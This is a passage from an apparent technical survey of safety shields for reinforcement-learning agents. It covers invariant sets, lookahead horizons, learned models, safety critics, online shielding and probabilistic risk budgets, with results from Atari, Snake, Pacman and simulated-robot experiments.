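The blocker had a safety rate of 100% in all ten tasks by the end of training. The amount of reward the agent lost varied widely by task. It lost none on the road, but in the pole-balancing task it earned only about a fifth as much as the unblocked agents. The comparison also favors the blocker in one respect, because the researchers gave it a backup policy and an invariant set, which the other two methods did not have.

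The most informative case is the hopping robot, whose state consists of 11 numbers. The researchers could verify only a limited invariant set around a balanced posture. With a horizon of 100 steps, the blocker intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for not falling, but the agent never controlled it. The long lookahead could not compensate for a backup policy that was unable to return the robot to the invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup policy and the size of the invariant set.

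### Safe endings in traffic

On a road, the states in which a car can remain safe change as other vehicles move. To account for this, Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define a state as invariably safe if the car can get from it to another invariably safe state without a collision. The final state in this recursive definition is the car standing still behind a stopped vehicle. They work backward in time from there, much like the backward calculation for $H^*$ but starting from safety instead of harm.

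One of their examples shows why a plan without a collision is not enough. A self-driving car plans to overtake the vehicle in front and considers two 3.5-second maneuvers, neither of which involves a collision. The first ends with the car traveling at 10.3 m/s, and the second ends with it traveling at 11.1 m/s and 2.7 m further along. The car could still stop without hitting the next vehicle ahead after the first maneuver, but not after the second. A blocker that looked 3.5 seconds ahead with no end condition would have permitted both.

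Calculating the exact set of safe states would take too long while driving, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that is quick to compute. It includes states where the car keeps a safe following distance and states where it has room to swerve into a lane that is itself safe. In the overtaking example, the calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor. To see how much the smaller set leaves out, they also computed a larger set that contains every safe state. The boundaries of the two sets were never more than 3.1 m apart.

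The sets also show how long the car can wait before it must act. In another example, a slower vehicle cuts in 15 m ahead of a car traveling at 20 m/s. The car is still in an invariably safe state because it can swerve into the next lane, but it must start within 0.15 seconds. If a stationary obstacle blocks that lane, the car remains safe only if the rules allow it to use the shoulder.

### Systems too large for an exact set

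The most common objection to invariant sets is that they are hard to find. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method for computing the largest one, divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values for each quantity, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 grid cells, and the hopping robot, described by 11 quantities, needs $10^{22}$. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) adds that a suitable barrier function is often hard to find, particularly when obstacles move, and that barrier functions usually exclude many safe states.

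The engineer can avoid much of this work by starting with a small set and looking ahead from it, because the largest set then never has to be computed. The set also doesn't have to be exact, as Pek and Althoff's calculation shows. But both shortcuts depend on the system having structure the engineer can use. Lanes and braking distances are well understood, but a robot that repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground is not, and Goodall and Belardinelli call verifying large enough sets for such systems an open challenge.

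Kochdumper and colleagues instead use a blocker that computes all the states the system could reach within a fixed time under every available action, including the effects of noise and measurement errors. The blocker removes the actions that could lead to harm and picks the remaining one closest to the agent's choice. This works better with moving obstacles and with systems that have many variables. On its own, the check covers only that fixed time, so a lasting guarantee still requires the system to be somewhere safe at the end.

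### Systems with nowhere safe to stop

A parked car is an easy case because doing nothing keeps it safe. An insulin pump is harder because switching it off prevents low glucose for now, but the person needs insulin, so it cannot stay off indefinitely. An aircraft is harder still because it cannot stop in midair.

An invariant set can also consist of moving states. For example, an aircraft can circle over a clear area until its fuel runs out. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* describes another option, in which a robot copies the motion of an object that is already moving. The check has to cover only the short time the robot takes to catch up, after which it keeps pace with the object. This works only if the object's future motion is certain.

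Some systems have no invariant set of any kind. The doubling system with unpredictable pushes and a six-step delay is one example, and LaValle's airplane in the cave may be another. No blocker can guarantee permanent safety there, however far ahead it looks. The designer can only change the system, for instance by adding faster sensors, or accept a guarantee with a time limit. Some roboticists have accepted a time limit. They keep a robot in states that are safe for a set period and hope that this is long enough to find the next plan.

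### When the model is wrong

An invariant set may not be safe if the model used to compute it is wrong. Suppose again that the engineer overestimates the brakes by 10%. The supposed invariant set then includes states from which the car can no longer stop in time. For a car on the edge of this set at 30 m/s, the model predicts that full braking will keep the spare distance constant, but the distance actually falls by about 0.27 m in the first step. The blocker could detect this discrepancy, but by then a crash is unavoidable.

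The usual remedy is to design for a range of models instead of one. If the engineer assumes brakes of only 5 m/s², the blocker keeps 90 m free at 30 m/s, and the guarantee holds for any real brakes at least that strong. When the brakes work normally, this is 15 m more than the car needs. Engineers can treat wind, slopes and sensor errors in the same way, as disturbances that the set must withstand. Each allowance shrinks the set, and allowances that are too large may leave it empty.

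Learning the model does not remove the difficulty. Goodall and Belardinelli's blocker allowed some violations early in training, when the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were still unreliable. Their proof assumes that these estimates are already sound. They also say that Li and Bastani's method for handling random disturbances relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee. A wrong model can cause the same failures with plain lookahead, so these problems are not reasons to drop the end condition. But "forever" in these proofs should be read as "for as long as the model holds".

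### When nobody knows what others will do

Pek and Althoff's guarantee assumes that other drivers obey certain traffic rules, such as not reversing in their lane and not accelerating while being overtaken. Some of these assumptions can be dropped, but the invariably safe sets then become smaller. Pek and Althoff argue that the self-driving car would not be accountable for a crash that another driver causes by breaking the rules, but their guarantee does not rule out such crashes.

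Fraichard's requirement that a robot among moving objects reason over unlimited time allows no such exceptions. Althoff and colleagues list it as one of three criteria for safe motion, along with accounting for the robot's own dynamics and for the future motion of the objects around it. They cite a comparison in which only methods that avoid inevitable collision states met all three. However, these methods require knowledge of the future that nobody has in a crowd.

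One response is to allow for everything other people might do. Suppose a robot can see 30 m in every direction, and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. Someone could be standing just out of view on any side, so the radius of the area certain to be empty shrinks by 1.5 m every second and reaches zero after 20 seconds. No plan of unlimited length can pass this test, so a robot that required one would classify every state as unsafe.

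Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, passive safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. They define a braking inevitable collision state as one from which the robot cannot stop before a collision, whatever it does. The blocker must keep the robot out of these states, which requires looking ahead only as far as the longest braking maneuver it considers. If the robot above can stop in 2 seconds, the area certain to be empty still extends 27 m when the robot comes to rest.

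In effect, this changes the definition of the catastrophe from any collision to a collision while the robot is moving. Standing still is then an invariant set again, even in a crowd, and braking is a backup policy that leads to it. The earlier argument for why the guarantee renews itself still applies, because the old plan already allowed for every way people could move.

Bouraine and her co-authors tested their check in a simulation of a car-like robot among three fixed and two moving obstacles. The check considered nine braking maneuvers with the same deceleration but different steering. Considering so few can make the check reject a state from which another maneuver would have worked, but it cannot make the check accept a state from which the robot cannot stop. They also proved that the robot can ignore everything beyond the edge of its view if it treats each point on the edge as a possible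 moving object, because anything coming from further away must cross that edge first.

Althoff and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk. They argue that a robot that avoids every possible collision in a busy pedestrian zone would have to stop and wait too often. Their estimate also accounts for people stepping aside. Fraichard, whose motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing," accepts that probabilities suit the uncertainty of the real world, but objects that a robot using them can only minimize risk and cannot formally guarantee anything.

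The value of the lesser guarantee depends on where the robot stops. Stopping protects people from a delivery robot on a sidewalk, but it does little to protect the passengers of a car stopped in a fast lane. For such cases, Bouraine and colleagues suggest a stronger version called passive friendly safety, in which the robot must also stop early enough for whatever is approaching to brake or steer around it. The blocker must then account for the other party's stopping time as well as the robot's own.

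## How far ahead can blockers look in practice?

To look ahead, a blocker must predict what each action will do. For an Atari game, the best way to do this is to run the game itself in an emulator, a program that runs the old console's games on a modern computer. The emulator can save the current state, try an action and then go back. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) introduces a blocker that does this, called the bounded-prescience shield. Because its predictions are exact, it misses an avoidable catastrophe only when its horizon is too short. A blocker that uses a learned model could also miss one because of a bad prediction.

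The researchers wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault or not stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. They call a rule "shallow" if the agent could always have avoided breaking it by acting differently within the last 10 frames (a sixth of a second).

Seven trained agents first played without a blocker, starting each game in 30 slightly different ways. An agent passed a rule only if it obeyed it in all 30 runs. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule were passes. All seven agents broke 24 of the rules, including the one about the overheating gun, which an agent can obey just by holding its fire.

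Giacobbe and colleagues then added the blocker, with a horizon of five steps, to two of the agents. One had been trained with an algorithm called DQN and the other with a newer one, IQN. Without further training, both agents obeyed every shallow rule in all 30 runs. Three steps were enough for the rules the researchers considered simple. The blocker also helped with some harder rules, mainly those the agent already obeyed in most runs.

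For many other rules, the blocker made no visible difference. The DQN agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the blocker, and the IQN agent broke 21. A short horizon could explain this, but so could the scoring and the rules themselves. A run failed after a single violation, so a blocker that saved 99 lives out of 100 would score the same as one that saved none. Some rules also required near-perfect play, such as one that counted every bowling throw short of a strike as a violation.

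A clearer example of too short a horizon comes from another bowling rule, which forbids missing all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss itself, and Giacobbe and colleagues say that a blocker would need to look that far ahead to prevent it.

### The cost of each extra step

An Atari agent can choose among 18 actions, so there are $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, possible sequences of five actions and about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. If a bowling agent chose an action every fourth frame, looking 200 frames ahead would take 50 steps and up to $10^{63}$ sequences. Faster hardware than these five-year-old experiments used would help very little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could search only two steps further in the same time.

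The bounded-prescience shield rarely has to search all the sequences. It first simulates what the agent would do by itself and searches for alternatives only if that leads to a violation. It stops at the first safe sequence it finds, and it stores the unsafe ones from earlier steps. The search therefore takes little computation while the agent is behaving safely and takes the most when the agent is in danger. An emulator can be paused during the search, but a car would keep moving.

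If the blocker finds no safe sequence, it lets the agent's own choice through. In that case, harm is certain within five steps whatever the agent does. A substitute action might still delay the harm or make it milder, but this blocker does not search for one.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, measured the added burden of looking more steps ahead in a different kind of blocker. The designer writes logical rules for what counts as dangerous, for example that a crash happens when the agent and a ghost are on the same square. A compiler turns the rules into a circuit, a fixed series of calculations that gives the probability that each action is safe. The blocker then makes the agent less likely to choose risky actions, rather than replacing them outright. The researchers tested horizons of one to four steps in a version of Pacman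 with moving ghosts.

| Horizon (steps) | Squares monitored | Circuit size | Time to evaluate | Violations (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | none reported |

The number of squares to monitor grows slowly with the horizon, but the number of ways the agent and the ghosts can move among them grows much faster. The agents trained for 600,000 steps. If each step requires one evaluation, they alone would take about four and a half days with a horizon of three and about 190 days with a horizon of four, which may be why there is no result for four.

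Looking further ahead reduced violations, and the agent's reward rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.86 on a normalized scale. The second step helped about twice as much as the third. The rules for the two-step version assume that the agent moves once and then stands still, while the ghosts can move to any neighboring square. The blocker can therefore detect a ghost that is two moves away, but it cannot find an escape that takes the agent two moves.

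### Learning a model to look ahead with

Most real systems have no emulator that a blocker can copy and rewind. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, in which the blocker learns its own model. A neural network compresses each observation, such as a screen image, into a short list of numbers called a latent state. The model learns how each action changes the latent state, and another network learns to classify latent states as safe or unsafe.

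Before each action, the blocker simulates up to 20 futures in which the agent keeps following its own policy. If too many of them contain a violation, it rejects the action and checks others until it finds one with a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

In work by He and colleagues, the blocker looked two steps ahead in a grid world and six in a driving task. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives that blocker's horizon as 15 steps, but 15 was the length of the simulated runs used to train the agent.

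In the grid world, the agent had to reach targets without entering red squares. In the driving task, a car had to get as close as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over. At each step, the controls had a 10% or 50% chance of sticking and repeating the previous action. The table gives averages over five trained agents. For comparison, the researchers tested the bounded-prescience shield, which could use the real simulator.

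| Task | Measure | No blocker | Latent shielding | Bounded-prescience shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | Violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grid, changing layout | Violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | Violations in training | 90 | 58 | 24 |
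| | Violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | Violations in training | 158 | 92 | 80 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Latent shielding worked much better after training than during it. In the grid with a changing layout, it reduced violations by 87% in testing but by only 8% in training. The blocker can detect harm only after training on examples of it. An untrained model may also classify safe states as unsafe and keep the agent from exploring, so He and colleagues left the blocker off at first and, in the grid world, phased it in gradually.

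A blocker that works too well can also limit what agents learn about their environment. Agents protected by the bounded-prescience shield learned a poorer model of the grid world, possibly because they never entered a red square. This does not matter while the real simulator is available, but it would if a learned model later had to replace it.

Neither task needs much foresight. In the grid world, the agent can stop right beside a red square, so looking one step ahead is enough. The road to the cliff is 10 units long. If full throttle adds one unit of speed per step, a car that accelerates from a standstill must start braking about halfway, at a speed of about 3.2 units per step. It then needs a little over three steps to stop. A horizon of six steps is more than enough, unless the controls stick several times in a row.

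### Why predictions get worse with depth

A learned model's mistakes build up as it predicts further ahead, which researchers call compounding error. The model makes its first prediction from a real observation, but it makes each later prediction from the previous one, so any mistake carries over into the later steps. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the mistakes can also take the simulation into states unlike any in the training data, where the model is even less accurate.

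How quickly the error grows depends on the system. In the doubling system described earlier, $x' = 2x + u$, an error of 0.001 in $x$ doubles at every step. It reaches 0.032 after five steps and just over 1 after ten, which is about the distance from the center of the safe range to its edge. In a system where disturbances fade on their own, the same error would shrink. Long predictions are therefore least reliable in systems where a small deviation grows into a catastrophe, and a blocker needs to look far ahead in those systems too.

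*Approximate Model-Based Shielding* includes a proof of how fast a probabilistic model's error can grow. If, for every state, the model's probability of every possible event at the next step is within $\alpha$ of the true one, then its probabilities after $t$ steps are within $\alpha t$ of the true ones. With an error of 1 percentage point per step, they could be off by up to 5 points after five steps and 30 after thirty.

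To keep the error in the estimated risk below $\epsilon$ over $n$ steps, the proof requires

$$\alpha \leq \frac{\epsilon}{n}.$$

The experiments used $\epsilon = 0.09$ and a horizon of 30, so the model's error would have to be at most 0.003 per step. Doubling the horizon would halve the permitted error. Simulating more futures does not help, because they all come from the same flawed model.

The bound is not very informative for models that predict exact positions. If a model is certain that a car will be 50.00 m from a wall and the car is actually 50.01 m away, it has given probability 1 to something that did not happen. By this measure its error is as large as possible, even though one centimeter rarely matters for blocking.

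### Adding a learned estimate of later risk

A blocker can look further ahead without simulating more steps by estimating what would happen after the simulation ends. The blocker in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), which builds on latent shielding, simulates 15 steps and then uses a neural network called a safety critic to estimate how much harm would follow. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* develops the method further.

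The robot beside the conveyor belt shows how a safety critic learns. When the robot falls into the acid, the critic learns that the last square of the belt is dangerous. It then learns the same about the square before, which leads to the last one, and so on back to the first. A robot that looks only two squares ahead can then avoid stepping onto the belt. This works backward from the harm, like the calculation of $H^*$, but it relies on experience instead of a complete description of the system. The critic therefore cannot flag a danger that has never occurred in the real environment or the model's simulations.

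The blocker combines the simulation and the critic into one score. A violation costs a fixed amount $K$, and each step of delay multiplies the cost by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A violation at step $t$ therefore costs $\gamma^{t-1}K$. For a horizon of 30 steps, a simulated future passes if its total cost is below

$$\gamma^{29}K.$$

A violation within 30 steps incurs a penalty of at least this much, and a later one incurs less. The blocker simulates 512 futures and permits the action only if at least 99% of them pass. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

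The rule leaves little room for error in the critic. Goodall and Belardinelli used $\gamma = 0.999$, which puts the cutoff at about 97.1% of the full cost. A violation certain to happen at step 16, just after the simulation ends, has a discounted cost of about 98.5% of the full cost. If the critic underestimates this by 1.5 percentage points, the rule accepts that future as safe.

The critic also averages over everything that might happen next. If the chance of a violation after step 15 is 90%, the critic's estimate should be at most 90% of the full cost, which is below the cutoff. Applied literally, the rule therefore rejects a future on the critic's estimate alone only if harm is almost certain. The blocker also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which makes it less likely to block safe actions but more likely to miss dangerous ones.

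In its first test, the method reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in the game Seaquest. These results came from one training run per game, and the researchers described them as preliminary. The later version used a newer learned model and was tested on five games, again with one run per game. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

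| Game | What counted as a violation | No blocker | With blocker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | being hit, overheating the gun | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | going out of bounds, breaking a shooting rule | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | being hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

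The blocked agents' best scores were as good as those of the unblocked agents or better, except in Enduro, where they were two points lower. Agents that were penalized for violations but had no blocker did less well, and in two of the games they had more violations than agents trained for reward alone.

But thousands of violations remained in every game. In Enduro, the blocked agent still crashed about once every 76 steps, more often than two agents of other types without a blocker.

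The comparison also doesn't show how much the long horizon helped. Thirty steps is two seconds of play, but the bounded-prescience shield could enforce Double Dunk's out-of-bounds rule, one of the shallow rules, by looking only five steps ahead. A blocker with a much shorter horizon might have achieved much of the reduction in that game. The researchers did not test the bounded-prescience shield alongside their own because they considered it too slow to use during training.

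### How large a penalty must be to outweigh delay

Discounting causes a similar problem for an agent that learns from penalties instead of a blocker. The further away the harm is, the less its penalty counts when the agent decides whether to take the decisive action. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty has to be for the agent to refuse the action despite the discounting.

In their setup, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. All other rewards are between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After a decisive action, the agent can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, where $H^*$ is the longest doomed time, before the penalties begin. The action is therefore worth at most

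$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and the worst it can then receive is $r_{\min}$ at every step. The safe action is therefore worth at least

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent will always prefer the safe action if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives the condition

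$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty when rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column is the discounted sum of the penalties from the moment of harm onward. For comparison, a safe state is worth at most 100.

| Longest doomed time $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed | Total penalty when harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
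| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

For long delays, the required penalty doubles about every 69 steps. Such large penalties make learning sensitive to small errors. With the penalty required for a 1,000-step delay, an agent that wrongly believed a harmless action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing immediate harm would lower its estimate of the action's value by about 230. That is more than twice the value of the best safe state, so the agent would avoid the action.

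Setting the penalty for too short a delay has the opposite effect. Suppose the designer assumes that $H^*$ is 10 and sets $C$ to 0.11, but some harms take 100 steps to arrive. A decisive action can then be worth about 59, so the agent may choose it over a safe course that earns less than 0.59 per step. The formula has some safety margin, because it compares the best possible reward on the way to harm with the worst possible reward for staying safe. Real choices are often less extreme, so a smaller penalty may be enough.

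### Horizons of 5 and 10 in simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues used this penalty in an algorithm that trains the agent on short simulated runs from a learned model. When a simulated run reaches harm, the agent receives the penalty and learns to avoid the actions that led there. The algorithm does not check or replace actions while the agent is running. The simulated runs should ideally be longer than $H^*$, but the designer usually does not know $H^*$, and errors compound more over longer runs.

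The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated robots that had to move forward. For three, a violation meant falling over. For the fourth, a running robot called the half-cheetah, it meant touching the ground with its head. They tried simulated runs of 5 and 10 steps and used 10 for all the main experiments because it worked slightly better. The algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than several safety methods that do not learn a model, with far fewer violations. Raising the penalty reduced violations further but slowed the agent's progress.

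These experiments do not directly test the formal guarantee, which requires the agent to plan for the worst of several predictions. The researchers used the average instead because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The small difference between 5 and 10 steps is also hard to interpret because the agent's estimates of future reward, like a safety critic, reflect harm beyond the end of the simulated run. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a fall more than five steps away even if no single simulation is long enough to contain both the mistake and the fall.

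### What happens when researchers vary the horizon

In the early experiments, a few extra steps of lookahead generally helped. In Pacman, the second and third steps each reduced violations by less than the step before. In Atari, three steps were enough for the simple rules. A 10-step simulation protected the sluggish puck in PuckWorld, where a blocker without lookahead had failed.

In the 2026 tests of recovery-based shielding described in the previous section, looking more steps ahead eventually added little except computing time. But recovery-based shielding requires every plan to end in an invariant set, so these tests can't show how far ahead a blocker without that requirement has to look.

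The theory predicts a leveling-off, since looking more than $H^*+1$ steps ahead changes no decisions when the model is perfect, but the horizon at which it happens depends on the task. In most of these tests, harm follows the decisive action within a few steps, so a blocker that looks 10 or 30 steps ahead misses little. Good results on such tests are evidence that short lookahead works for harms that arrive quickly, but only weak evidence about a harm that takes 200 steps to arrive. For that harm, an exact search would take too much computation, a learned model might be too inaccurate, and a safety critic might have no experience to learn from.

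A better test would vary only the delay. In the plant where nobody can stop the flood timer, researchers could set the timer to 5, 50 or 500 steps and test each blocker with a horizon just shorter than the delay and one just long enough. A blocker with an exact model should always fail with the shorter horizon and always succeed with the longer one. If a blocker with a learned model did worse as the delay grew, even with a long enough horizon, the drop in performance would measure how much its prediction errors matter. Of the tasks described here, the bowling rule comes closest to such a test, but its delay of hundreds of frames was far longer than the bounded-prescience shield could search.

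## What changes when outcomes are random?

The division into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe states depends on what can happen, not on how likely it is. This can be a problem when outcomes are random. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically at every step, whatever the agent does. No course of action is certain to avoid failure forever, so no state is safe, and a blocker that permitted only actions leading to safe states would have to block every action.

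If the chance of harm is $p$ at every step, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For this machine, the risk grows as follows.

| Steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Failure is certain eventually but may come at any step, so the machine has no longest doomed time $H^*$. A blocker would have to look about 46,000 steps ahead to find 99% of the risk, and about 69,000 to find 99.9%.

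Even when outcomes are random, it is sometimes possible to guarantee that harm will never happen. A parked car, for example, may face no risk at all. The total risk over an unlimited run can also stay small if the risk at each step shrinks quickly enough. If the machine's chance of failure halved at every step, the total would be less than 2 in 10,000. But where some risk remains at every step, a designer can only limit how likely the harm is, and has to say over what period.

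### Online shielding

One approach is to limit the risk over the next few steps. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a blocker that calculates this risk while the agent is running, instead of preparing an answer for every state in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for stopping at a finite horizon: the chance of breaking a safety rule in the long run is often 100%, and errors in the model may add up over time.

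They tested the blocker in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off the other snake. The agent makes decisions only at crossings, so the blocker can use the time between them:

1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the blocker works out every position the opponent could be in by the time the snake reaches the next crossing, and how likely each one is.
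2. From each of these positions, it adds everything that could happen in the following $h$ steps. The result is a small model of the near future.
3. For each corridor the agent could choose at the crossing, a program called a model checker calculates the chance of a collision within the horizon, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterward.
4. When the snake arrives, the blocker removes the corridors that are too risky.

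If the opponent chooses a turn in the meantime, the blocker can repeat the calculation with one fewer unknown. The threshold for "too risky" can be fixed, such as 1%, or set relative to the risk of the safest corridor. If no corridor meets the fixed limit, the blocker permits the safest one, so the agent always has a move.

The calculation took less than a second in every trial for horizons up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the slowest trial took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds. An earlier blocker for a similar game took about 6 hours to compute all its answers in advance with a horizon of 10. But the online version has no guaranteed finishing time, so it suits agents that can wait, such as a service robot at the end of a corridor.

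With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained and tested without the blocker. The researchers also trained neural-network agents and rewarded them for cutting off the opponent, which meant taking risks. When the blocker applied a 1% limit during testing, none of these agents lost a game through a collision. As in the Pong experiments, the blocker had to stay in place after training. When tested without it, the agent trained with the blocker won 698 of 1,000 games, while one trained without it won 870.

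In a version of the game that rewarded eating apples, agents trained with a 1% limit earned slightly less reward than agents trained with a 50% limit. The stricter blocker kept the snake away from apples that carried even a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

### Risk that a short window misses

There were no collisions in Snake, but the blocker's rule could not have guaranteed that result. Suppose that at every step an agent can choose between a slow action with no risk and a fast one with a 1% chance of harm. A blocker looks ten steps ahead and allows a risk of up to 1% over those steps. It permits the fast action because it calculates the risk as if the agent will go slowly for the next nine steps. It repeats this calculation at every step, so it never stops an agent that always chooses the fast action. That agent has a 9.6% chance of causing harm within ten steps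 and a 63% chance within 100.

Könighofer and colleagues mention the alternative of assuming the riskiest behavior after the action. This would fix the problem but block far too much. In the example, even the slow action would exceed the limit, because the agent might go fast for the next nine steps.

The blocker in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does not count the risk an agent has already taken. This keeps the calculation manageable but makes it difficult to limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that blockers which test each action against a local threshold cannot guarantee any limit on that total.

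A short window also counts any harm beyond its end as zero. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of starting the unstoppable 100-step flood timer. A blocker with a horizon of 15 calculates a risk of zero and permits the action. If the timer starts, the blocker detects the flood when it is 15 steps away. By then every action leads to the flood, so none is riskier than another and the blocker permits them all.

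*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lengthens the lookahead window by checking a whole maneuver of several steps at once. A neural network learns to estimate the chance that the agent will complete the maneuver safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with no loss in task performance. But the estimate covers only the maneuver, so a blocker using it would still miss harm that came later.

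### Dividing a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set one limit for the whole run and make the agent carry it as a budget. The blocker first needs $\beta(s)$, the smallest achievable chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$. This is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. Otherwise

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

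where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$.

A computer can solve this equation by starting with $\beta = 0$ in every state that is not unsafe and repeatedly updating the values. After $n$ rounds, the result is the smallest chance of harm within $n$ steps, which is what a blocker with a horizon of $n$ would calculate. This result can be lower than the long-run risk but never higher, so the researchers use a method that also approaches the answer from above, and take the higher figure.

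The agent starts with a budget $q$, the largest chance of harm the designer will accept. With each action, it also assigns a budget $q(s')$ to every possible next state. The assignment must satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \leq q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \geq \beta(s').$$

The first condition stops the average budget from rising. The second gives each state at least the risk that the agent cannot avoid there.

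Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.10 and wants to take a shortcut. It will reach a dry path with probability 0.8, and can continue from there without risk. It will slide onto an icy ramp with probability 0.2, and even the most careful crossing of the ramp has a 20% chance of a fall. The ramp therefore needs a budget of at least 0.20, which uses up 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the original budget. That leaves 0.06 for the dry path, which the robot reaches only 80% of the time, so its budget there can be up to 0.06/0.8 = 0.075.

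If the robot reaches the dry path, it may try to run, with a 5% chance of falling. A fall is an unsafe state and needs a budget of 1, so running uses 0.05 of its 0.075 budget. The remaining 0.025 goes to the 95% of cases where the robot stays upright, which gives it a budget of 0.025 / 0.95, or about 0.026, from then on.

| Outcome after two steps | Probability | Budget assigned | Share of the original budget |
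|---|---|---|---|
| Robot slid onto the ramp | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Robot ran on the dry path and fell | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Robot ran on the dry path and stayed up | 0.76 | 0.026 | 0.02 |

The agent could instead assign 0.50 to the ramp and nothing to the dry path. It could then cross the ramp quickly, at a 50% risk of falling, but could not run on the path. The blocker would reject an assignment that allowed both the fast crossing and the budget of 0.075 on the path, because it would take 0.16. Within the limit, the agent can learn to take risks where they bring the most reward.

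The total risk can't exceed the original budget, because every unsafe state needs a budget of 1 and the average budget never rises. Like a blocker that uses an invariant set, this one examines only the next states when it runs, since $\beta$ accounts for everything later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent trained this way stays within the limit. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy the blocker permits earns as much as any policy within the limit.

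In the experiments, agents with a blocker stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. One task was a version of Pacman with a single ghost, where the chance of being caught had to stay below 1% over a game of up to 1,000 steps. The model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. Two methods without a blocker, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also seemed to learn to stay within the limit but earned less reward in every task. The blocker slowed learning, especially in a grid world where the direct route crossed lava and the agent had to find a safer way around.

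### Fixed allowances and discounted budgets

A simpler scheme gives each step a fixed allowance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) permits an action if taking it and then following a backup policy keeps the chance of ever reaching harm below that step's allowance. If the total limit over $T$ steps is $\epsilon$, each allowance can be $\epsilon/T$, so a 1% limit over 10,000 steps gives each step an allowance of one in a million.

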